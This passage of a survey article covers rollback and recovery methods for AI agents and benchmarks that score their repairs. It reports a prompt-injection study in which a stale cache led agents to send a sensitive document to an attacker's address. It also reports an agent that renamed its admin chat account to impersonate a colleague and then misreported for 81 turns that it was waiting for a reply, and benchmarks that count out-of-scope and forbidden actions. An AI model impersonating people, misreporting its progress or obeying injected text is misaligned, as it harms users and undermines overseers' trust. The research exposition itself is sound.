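Restoring files can leave the model with outdated information about them. If the user changes the database timeout back to 5 seconds, but the conversation still shows the agent raising it to 60, the model may keep assuming it is 60. According to Google's instructions for Gemini CLI, after reverting only the code, the user may need to tell the model that the files have changed.

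Rewinding the conversation along with the files removes the contradiction. But then the model has no record of having tried a longer timeout, and it may well try it again.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems by restoring the files and the conversation together and adding a note about what went wrong. The system saves a checkpoint of the files and conversation before each of the model's decisions. When the agent concludes that it is stuck, it can call a rewind tool, which shows a summary of each earlier step. The agent chooses a checkpoint and writes a note on what it has learned, such as which theories it has ruled out. The system then restores that checkpoint and adds the notes from all the abandoned attempts.

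AgentRewind takes the earlier part of the conversation from a log and doesn't run the old commands again, so a message sent before the checkpoint isn't sent twice. It restores only the workspace folder, so packages installed elsewhere and changes to external services remain.

One of the test tasks shows why the choice of checkpoint matters. An agent running GPT-5.4 mini had to repair Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, and then catalogue a set of image files. Six of the files were deliberately faulty and had to stay that way, so that the tests could check that the library rejected them. The agent repaired the library but ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which replaced the six faulty files with valid ones. The researchers compared three ways to continue:

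- An agent that simply carried on made new faulty files, but their contents didn't match the originals. It met nine of the ten requirements.
- An agent that started over after each failure got the original files back but lost the repaired library each time. After 26 restarts it met eight.
- With AgentRewind, the agent went back to just before it ran the catalogue program. It kept the repair, recovered the six files and had a note about the wrong setting. It met all ten.

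### Results for AgentRewind

Zhuang and colleagues tested the system mainly on MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering tasks that they built from five existing benchmarks. Each task has 5 to 12 requirements, which the agent can't see. Each time the agent submits its work, a program shows it the first requirement it hasn't met. The run ends when the agent meets all the requirements or fails the same one five times in a row.

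AgentRewind raised the share of tasks that GPT-5.4 completed in the research harness mini-SWE-agent from 62.2% to 87.8%. In two other harnesses, the gains were 23.2 and 15.8 percentage points. The researchers also continued each of 50 failed runs twice from the same point, once with AgentRewind and once without. The agents completed 15 of the tasks with it and four without it.

The researchers then removed one part of the system at a time:

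| What went back to the checkpoint | Notes from failed attempts | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the agent carried on | No | 62.2% |
| Files and conversation | Yes | 87.8% |
| Files only | Yes | 65.9% |
| Conversation only | Yes | 43.9% |
| Files and conversation | No | 51.2% |

Two of these partial rewinds did worse than no rewind. Rewinding only the conversation left the failed attempt's changes in the files but removed most of the record of them. Claude Code's option to restore the conversation and keep the current code creates the same mismatch, although a user may have a good reason to choose it, such as keeping a working repair. When both the files and the conversation were rewound without notes, the agents probably repeated some of their mistakes.

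Restoring only the files did slightly better than carrying on, but the difference was three tasks and could be chance. Across the main experiments, all three repeat runs had the same outcome for only about 75% of tasks.

MettleBench may favour AgentRewind. Many of its tasks involve operations that the usual tools can't reverse, such as deleting a database column, and returning to a checkpoint helps most with these. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which other researchers built, AgentRewind raised the success rate from 78.7% to 83.1%, a gain of four tasks out of 89. Starting over after each failure instead lowered the rate to 70.8%.

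These results measure how many tasks the agents completed and don't count leftover files or changes. The agent returns to an earlier state when it is stuck. If its third attempt works, it has no reason to go back, so changes from the first two can remain.

### Choosing when to go back and what to keep

AgentRewind relies on the agent to recognise that it is stuck. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) instead leaves this judgement to a reviewer, which is a separate call to the same model. Its method, Rollback-Induced Reflection, has three parts.

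The first decides when to go back. The reviewer examines the session at regular intervals and when the agent asks for a rollback, but the agent's request never triggers a rollback by itself. If the reviewer sees no need to go back, it rates how urgently it should check again, from 0 to 1. In the standard setting, the next check comes after four steps at the highest urgency and after eight at the lowest.

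The second part decides how far to go back. The model picks out the stretch of the session that probably caused the failure, then compares the checkpoints in that stretch and looks for the latest one without the cause of the failure, so that going back removes the problem and discards as little useful work as possible.

The third part selects what to keep in a memory stored outside the checkpoints: the goal, facts about the environment, a history of earlier attempts and an explanation of the latest failure. The memory leaves out the current state, which the model gets from the restored conversation. After a rollback in the sales-report example, the memory could include "the database connection works" and "raising the timeout to 60 didn't help", but it shouldn't include "the timeout is 60", which is no longer true. The agent has to recheck any fact that depended on a change the rollback reversed.

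Yu and colleagues tested the method on three benchmarks: household tasks in a text-based world (ALFWorld), simulated science experiments (ScienceWorld), and questions that require tools such as web search (GAIA). The table shows the average success rate across the three.

| Model | No recovery method | Best competing method | Rollback-Induced Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 39.2% | 43.9% | 47.0% |
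| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.9% | 62.9% (no recovery method) | 69.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 71.9% | 73.5% | 76.5% |

The method had the highest success rate in eight of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was GAIA with Qwen3.8-27B, where Reflexion, which gives the agent written feedback without restoring anything, scored two points higher. Yu and colleagues suggest that the 24-step limit left the agent too few steps to benefit from going back.

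An older rollback method, GA-Rollback, did worse than using no recovery method with two of the three models. With DeepSeek-V3, it lowered the average from 62.9% to 47.7%. On ScienceWorld, it rolled back about three times per task, while the new method did so about once. Rolling back often therefore doesn't guarantee better results.

On ScienceWorld with DeepSeek-V3, the full method solved 76.8% of tasks. Keeping the memory without restoring the environment solved 70.5%, restoring without the memory solved 69.4%, and using no recovery method solved 67.9%. As with AgentRewind, most of the gain came from combining restoration with memory, but the full method made almost ten extra model calls per task.

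Yu and colleagues also prove that the best strategy with a free choice of checkpoints is at least as good as the best one with a restricted choice, because the free strategy can always copy the restricted one. The proof doesn't show that a real model will choose well. They didn't compare their method with AgentRewind in an experiment, and none of the three benchmarks tests troubleshooting on a computer. The two studies agree that an agent needs both the restored state and a record of the failure, but how much this helps in ordinary troubleshooting is unknown.

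### Model state that survives a rollback

Even after the files and the conversation are restored to the checkpoint, the server running the model may still hold data from the abandoned attempt. Servers often keep the intermediate results that a model computes from the conversation in a key-value cache, so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for each new word. If the application removes part of the conversation but keeps using the old cache, the removed text can still influence the model.

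Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, report that a cache kept after an aborted branch changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 audited cases. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites this result as an example of incomplete restoration.

In Zhang and Yang's test, an agent had to send a sensitive document to an approved recipient. The agent first read text that named an attacker's address as the recipient. The application then rejected that branch of the conversation, deleted it and asked the agent to finish the task. In 25 cases, the agent sent the document to the attacker, even though the address was not in the text the model received at that step.

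The 63 cases combined seven openly available models, three sources for the attacker's text (a retrieved document, a tool's output or a user message) and three wordings. The researchers gave the model the same final text with the old cache and with a new one built from the cleaned conversation. None of the 63 cases went wrong with the new cache. The same 25 went wrong with the old cache and when the researchers left the attacker's text in the conversation, so for those models, keeping the cache had the same effect on the decision as never deleting the text.

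The result applies only under certain conditions:

- The application has to continue from the same saved cache after the rollback. Some servers, including those using the common software vLLM, reuse cached results only for text that is in the new request, so they aren't affected. Zhang and Yang couldn't determine how commercial providers' hidden caches behave.
- The model has to act on the leftover data. Phi-3.5-mini and GLM-4-9B did so in all nine of their cases and Granite-3.3-8B in six. Qwen2.5-14B did so once, and the other three models never did.
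- An attacker supplied the rejected text. It didn't have to be a command, since a neutral statement of the recipient was enough in 7 of 21 cases. An agent's own abandoned theory might have a similar effect, but the study didn't test this.

The researchers chose the combinations, so 25 of 63 is not an estimate of how often rollbacks fail in practice.

An application's rollback feature doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Zhang and Yang repeated the test with LangGraph, an agent-building framework that can return a session to an earlier state. LangGraph restored the conversation correctly, but the old cache still changed the decision in 25 of 45 cases. Telling the model to distrust rejected content wasn't a reliable defence either. Three methods each prevented every failure in the cases where the researchers compared them: rebuilding the cache from the restored conversation, cutting off the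 part of the cache that belonged to the abandoned branch, and loading a copy saved before that branch.

Shah and Kathrotia add that a complete rollback must also cover the agent's long-term memory. If an agent saves the note "this service needs a 60-second timeout" during a failed attempt, a later session could read it and raise the timeout again. They recommend that the harness record which snapshots of the files, conversation, memory and cache belong together, so a program can check after a rollback that all four match. The program can't check the cache if a commercial provider hides it.

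## Undoing changes to live services

Restoring a snapshot works for a folder that only the agent uses, but a live service keeps changing while the agent works on it. Suppose an agent takes a snapshot of an online shop's database at 2:00 p.m., tries a repair that fails, and restores the snapshot at 2:20. This removes the agent's changes and every order that customers placed in those 20 minutes. The payment company has still charged the customers, and the warehouse may already be packing orders that the shop no longer has a record of. PocketOS had this problem on a larger scale when it restored its old backup.

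Restoring only the agent's machine causes a different mismatch. In *Planarian*'s example, an agent corrects records in a remote database and writes a local report about the corrections. If the user rolls back the local files, the report no longer matches the database.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for the next 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The account kept the wrong name. Restoring the agent's files and conversation wouldn't have changed it back, because the chat service stored the name.

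Wang and colleagues had a Claude model analyse 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. By its assessment, restoring the agent's own state to just before the first mistake would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again, so external changes were not the only obstacle to recovery.

### Compensating actions and sagas

Compensating actions, such as cancelling a rented server or refunding a payment, can leave other people's changes in place. In the shop example, orders placed in the meantime would remain.

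In 1987, the database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described the saga, a way to organise such actions. A saga divides a long job into steps that each take effect immediately and pairs each step with a compensating action. If a step fails, the program runs the compensating actions for the completed steps, starting with the most recent.

For example, suppose an agent thinks a shop's website is slow because its cache, a server that keeps copies of frequently used data, is too small. The agent plans three steps:

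| Step | Action | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rent a larger cache server | Cancel the server |
| 2 | Switch the shop to the new server | Switch the shop back to the old server |
| 3 | Raise the limit on connections to the cache | Restore the old limit |

Step 3 fails because the agent lacks permission to change the limit. That step changed nothing, so the program only has to switch the shop back to the old server and then cancel the new one. In the opposite order, it would cancel a server that the shop was still using.

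A saga normally reverses a job because one of its steps failed. In troubleshooting, all three steps could succeed but leave the website slow. To prevent leftover changes, a failed check at the end of the attempt also has to trigger the reversal.

Sagas were also designed for jobs whose steps a programmer knows in advance. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) points out that this assumption fails when a language model chooses the sequence of steps. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes one system, SagaLLM, that has the model write the compensating actions when it plans the job. But if the model misunderstands what a step does, the compensating action it writes for that step may be wrong.

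### Actions that nothing can fully reverse

Some actions have an exact inverse, but others can't be reversed or leave a cost behind. Kang and colleagues divide tool calls into five types:

1. Another call reverses the action exactly.
2. Another call reverses it exactly, but only while some condition holds.
3. Another call reverses most of it, with a loss such as a cancellation fee.
4. The action permanently uses something up.
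5. The action has an effect outside the system that no call can reverse.

POLAR, a filter for agents, gives each action a score from 0 (irreversible) to 1 (fully reversible). A sequence of actions gets the score of its least reversible step. People set the scores by hand for each tool, so the scores depend on their judgement. With its threshold of 0.80, POLAR rejects an otherwise reversible booking if a cancellation fee lowers the score to 0.7.

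Blocking such actions can prevent an agent from doing its job. Kang and colleagues tested the filter with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. The average task score rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. The small model Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.351 to 0.462 on the airline tasks, but the larger gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213 on the retail tasks. These scores don't directly measure how much harm the filter prevented.

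*L3M* (2026), a paper on a harness for agents, lists sending changes to a remote Git repository and requesting a web page as actions that the harness can't undo. The harness limits the damage these can do by restricting which repositories and websites the agent can reach. The paper also distinguishes restoring an agent's state from undoing what others have seen. For instance, an agent can delete a message it sent to customers, but some may already have acted on it.

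Alternatively, an agent can postpone irreversible actions until its fix has passed a check. An agent repairing an order system could hold outgoing emails in a queue and discard them if the repair fails. This doesn't work if the check requires sending an email, though the agent could send that email to a test address.

### Failed reversals, repeated actions and other people's changes

A compensating action can also fail. In the cache example, the shop's settings service might be down when the program tries to switch the shop back to the old server. Canceling the new server at that point would cause an outage, so the program should stop, try again later, and alert a person if the reversal keeps failing. An expiry time on the new server would be dangerous because the shop still depends on that server.

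*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) lists five points at which a job can fail, including during compensation. Its experiments cover three of the others: before a change begins, while it is under way, and after it takes effect but before the agent receives confirmation.

A lost confirmation can lead an agent to repeat an action. Suppose the agent charges a customer $1,200 for a subscription, but the connection drops before the payment service replies. The agent sees an error and tries again, and the customer pays twice.

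Sah and colleagues tested this on 12 business workflows with two small, older Llama models, running each trial once normally and once with the confirmation removed. The agents succeeded in 83.5% of normal runs. When the trials that had succeeded were run without the confirmation, the agents succeeded in only 46.7% of them. Simply retrying duplicated a change in 53.3% of trials. Two newer commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, also did worse after a fault than in normal runs.

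An idempotency key can prevent duplicates, but only if the service checks it. The key is a label that stays the same when a program repeats a request, so the service can recognise the repeat and ignore it. In the experiment, three of the 12 workflows used services that checked keys, and agents that sent keys caused no duplicates there. Three others avoided duplicates in different ways, for example because the database rejected a second copy. The remaining six had no protection, and in five of them every trial produced a duplicate. Adding keys to all requests therefore lowered the overall duplicate rate only from 53.3% to 45.4%.

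An agent can also accidentally make the key ineffective. Wang and colleagues point out that a model writes a new request when it retries. If the wording changes, a key computed from the request may change too. The harness can avoid this by saving the first request with its key and resending both unchanged.

A lost confirmation also makes compensation harder. If the agent can't tell whether a charge went through, it can't tell whether to refund it, so it should first query the payment service. Sah and colleagues found that such checks made recovery considerably safer. A record kept only on the agent's side barely helped because it couldn't show what had happened at the remote service, and duplicates occurred in 51.7% of trials.

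Restoring an agent to an earlier point can cause the same duplication, because the agent may no longer have a record of a payment it already made. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes research in which a restored agent could also regain a permission that was meant to expire. The proposed remedy is to record irreversible effects and account for them before the agent continues.

An otherwise correct compensating action can do harm if someone else has changed the service in the meantime. Suppose one agent raises a timeout from 5 seconds to 60, and a second agent then lowers it to 20 because requests are piling up. If the first agent restores the timeout to 5, it discards the second agent's change. It can avoid this by restoring the old value only if the timeout is still 60.

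That check doesn't detect new dependencies, for instance if another team has started using the new cache server.

### STRATUS and transactional non-regression

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that repairs cloud services and reverses repairs that make things worse. It uses four separate agents to detect the failure, diagnose it, carry out the repair and, if necessary, undo it.

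STRATUS measures how badly the service is doing with a severity score:

`severity = w1 × alerts + w2 × broken service guarantees + w3 × unhealthy machines`

The weights `w1`, `w2` and `w3` are positive numbers. With all three set to 1, a service with nine alerts, four broken guarantees and two unhealthy machines has a severity of 15. A complete outage has infinite severity.

Each repair attempt is a transaction, a group of commands that STRATUS keeps or reverses as a whole:

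1. The repair agent records the state of the service before it starts.
2. It runs its commands, up to a limit of 20.
3. It measures the severity again. If the service is running and the severity is no higher than before, STRATUS keeps the changes. Otherwise, the undo agent reverses them.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the rule with these repairs:

| Repair | Severity before, during and after | Decision | Final severity |
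|---|---|---|---|
| Move work off a machine | 12, 18, 9 | Keep | 9 |
| Upgrade a program | 15, 22, 11 | Keep | 11 |
| Install a faulty version | 15, 24, 30 | Reverse | 15 |

Transactional non-regression is the guarantee that, outside a transaction, the severity is never higher than when STRATUS first detected the failure. This follows from the rule because each transaction either ends with a severity no higher than before or returns the service to its earlier state.

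The guarantee doesn't cover what happens during a transaction. The upgrade, for example, temporarily raised the severity from 15 to 22. Chen and colleagues call this intermediate state hidden because the other agents don't see it, but customers could still notice it.

STRATUS reverses a transaction only if the severity rises or the service crashes, so an attempt that neither helps nor harms stays in place. For example, if an agent raises a timeout and the severity stays at 15, STRATUS keeps the longer timeout. The rule therefore prevents damage that shows up in the severity score, but allows leftovers of the kind that cause trouble later. A successful transaction can also contain unneeded changes, because STRATUS evaluates all the changes in a transaction together.

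Reversing every attempt that doesn't lower the severity would remove more leftovers. But some repairs need several transactions before any alert clears, and this stricter rule would undo their first steps.

#### How the undo agent works

STRATUS keeps a stack, a list from which it takes the most recent entry first. Each entry contains a command, the resource it changed and that resource's earlier state. If the repair agent changed a program's settings twice, the undo agent first restores the settings from between the two changes, then the original ones. The undo agent follows the list without deciding which changes to keep.

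This works well with Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines. Kubernetes stores a description of how each program should run and adjusts the machines to match it, so the undo agent can resubmit the earlier description. STRATUS rejects actions it can't undo or replaces them with reversible ones. For example, if an agent tries to delete a file, STRATUS moves it to backup storage instead.

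The guarantee assumes that only one agent can change the service at a time, that an undo restores the earlier state exactly, and that each transaction has a limited number of commands. STRATUS can enforce the first assumption among its own agents, but its lock wouldn't prevent an engineer or an unrelated program from making changes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that exact undo is difficult for data inside applications and for interactions with outside systems.

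In tests on two sets of cloud failures, STRATUS had at least 1.5 times the success rate of the other agents with each model tested (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3, all now far out of date). Chen and colleagues attribute much of its success on complex problems to its ability to undo a repair and try another. But STRATUS also differs from its competitors in its specialised agents and tools, so comparing their success rates can't show how much undoing contributed.

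### How Planarian combines snapshots with compensating actions

*Planarian* describes a system that rolls back an agent's local files and running programs together with its changes to a remote service. Each saved state, called a statepoint, consists of a local snapshot and a position in the list of requests that the agent has sent to the service.

All of these requests go through a proxy, a program between the agent and the service. The prototype's proxy handles databases that use SQL, a common language for reading and changing data. Before the database carries out a request, the proxy adds commands that save what it needs to reverse the change:

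| Agent's request | What the proxy saves | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|
| Delete 40 test orders | The contents of all 40 rows | Add the rows again |
| Change three prices | The old version of the three rows | Restore the old values |
| Add a customer | The identifier of the new row | Delete that row |

The database applies the request and the added commands together or not at all, so a change can't go through without the information needed to undo it. The proxy rejects requests it can't make reversible.

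Planarian returns to a statepoint by stopping the local programs and reversing the database requests made since then, most recent first. It then restores the files and restarts the programs from their saved state. The agent keeps its full conversation. To show the agent which changes no longer exist, Planarian adds a description of the restored state and the results of earlier attempts.

Planarian can also make a second copy of the local environment so that the agent can try two ideas separately. If the remote database can't make a separate copy of its data, Planarian blocks the second environment from using the database, because the two attempts could interfere with each other.

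One of Planarian's main assumptions is that nobody else changes the data the agent reads or writes, which is often untrue of a live service. Suppose an agent changes a product's price and a colleague then corrects the product's description in the same row. Restoring the saved row could bring back the old price but erase the colleague's correction. Planarian therefore suits a database reserved for one agent better than a shop's main database. Extending Planarian to another kind of service would require new rules for reversing that service's requests.

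#### What the experiments measured

The main test of remote rollback used 50 tasks on a PostgreSQL database. The researchers recorded an agent's requests, then replayed them with and without Planarian. With Planarian, they saved a statepoint after each request and also rolled back the database and the local environment. The saves and rollbacks added 3% to the total time. Individual database requests took about 1.3 times as long, but the agent spent most of its time waiting for the model.

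The test shows that database changes can be recorded and reversed with little overhead. Because the researchers replayed recorded requests, it doesn't show whether rollback helps an agent complete more database tasks. It also doesn't cover cases where other people change the data.

The paper's most striking result comes from a Mario video game, in which an agent that could return to earlier points scored 15 times as high on "task quality" as one that couldn't. In Flappy Bird and a simplified version of Minecraft, the score was 1.4 times as high. Being able to retry a difficult jump is useful in a game, but a live service can have customers who keep placing orders while the agent goes back, and the Mario game doesn't test that.

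In tests on local system administration and software setup tasks, Planarian added at most about 3% to completion time. A simpler method that copied the full state each time added 20% and 59%.

### What benchmarks count as a successful repair

*Always-On Agents* notes that researchers often propose rollback methods but rarely measure how well agents recover with them. Benchmarks for repairing live services have begun to measure the results of an agent's actions, but they mostly check the fault and the health of the service.

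*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) creates 90 failures in working cloud systems. In one, programs wait only 50 milliseconds for a connection and try again up to 30 times. A brief slowdown triggers so many retries that the system stays overloaded after the original cause has gone.

After a repair attempt, SREGym checks whether the agent has removed the fault and the system is healthy, including whether users' requests succeed and the necessary programs are running. Between 40.4% and 78.5% of repairs passed, depending on the agent and model. A repair can pass even if the agent leaves behind an unneeded server or a longer timeout, as long as the system works.

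In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a continuous stream of failures. Each run introduced about 60 faults over an hour, with around six active at a time, followed by 30 minutes without new faults. The agent could act every two minutes. The benchmark split the credit for each fault equally among connecting the alerts to the fault, finding its cause, and repairing it in time.

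SRE-Marathon also measures how often an agent acts where it shouldn't:

`intervention risk = (out-of-scope actions + forbidden attempts) / (executed actions + forbidden attempts)`

An action is out of scope if it changes a service that the fault couldn't have affected. Forbidden attempts include trying to read protected passwords. Suppose an agent carries out 20 actions, three of them out of scope, and the benchmark blocks one forbidden attempt. The agent's risk is (3 + 1) / (20 + 1), or about 0.19. The blocked attempt is added to the denominator too because it isn't among the 20 executed actions.

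Tian and colleagues tested ten methods. Nine used a language model, and they ran each with both Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, so Claude Code ran without Anthropic's own models. The tenth, Runbook, follows fixed rules without a model.

| Method | Risk with Kimi K2.5 | Risk with GPT-5.6 Luna | Overall scores out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent | 0.014 | 0.000 | 41.3 and 31.3 |
| Runbook (no model) | 0.028 | 0.028 | 33.5 |
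| ORBIT | Not given | Not given | 25.6 and 25.9 |
| ReAct | 0.217 | 0.349 | 25.4 and 16.3 |
| RAG | 0.015 | 0.000 | 23.5 and 8.2 |
| OpsMem | 0.200 | 0.000 | 19.8 and 21.0 |
| COCA | 0.051 | 0.103 | 19.6 and 28.0 |
| Claude Code | 0.000 | 0.000 | 13.4 and 14.3 |
| Codex | 0.171 | 0.104 | 8.1 and 20.4 |
| OpenSRE | 0.000 | 0.158 | 3.7 and 8.3 |

No method attempted a forbidden action, so these risk scores are the share of actions that were out of scope. For ReAct with GPT-5.6 Luna, that share was about a third.

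The best overall score, 41.3, came mostly from recognising faults and finding their causes. Keep-agent repaired only 1.7% of faults while they were active, and no method averaged more than 2.4%. Claude Code had a risk score of zero but repaired nothing in time, so a low risk score is weak evidence that an agent can repair services safely.

Actions within scope can also do harm. RAG with Kimi K2.5 had a risk of only 0.015, but users had 50.5% more failed or slow requests than in a run where nobody intervened.

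The risk formula doesn't account for whether an agent later reverses its failed changes. In one case, a service was running the wrong version of a program, and the correct repair was to return to the previous version. Claude Code first made two configuration changes that didn't help. It found the right repair two minutes before the benchmark removed the fault, too late for the repair to take effect. Its risk score was zero, which implies that the two failed changes counted as within scope.

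Neither SREGym nor SRE-Marathon counts the unneeded but harmless-looking settings, servers and scripts that remain after a successful repair, or shows which of them came from failed attempts. SRE-Marathon's risk score counts an out-of-scope change even if the agent reverses it a minute later, but an unneeded change within scope can stay indefinitely without raising the score.

*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does check for cleanup. It tested 18 combinations of agent and model on 12 infrastructure tasks, three times each. The agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked and 80.9% of those on whether the repair lasted, for example through a restart. They passed only 38.9% of the cleanup checks, and all 18 combinations left something behind.

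Not every task had every type of check, so the three percentages don't track the same set of repairs through each stage. The cleanup checks also cover work such as removing resources as the task instructed and clearing traces of the original incident. An agent can fail these checks without having made a failed repair attempt, so 61.1% isn't the rate at which failed attempts leave something behind.
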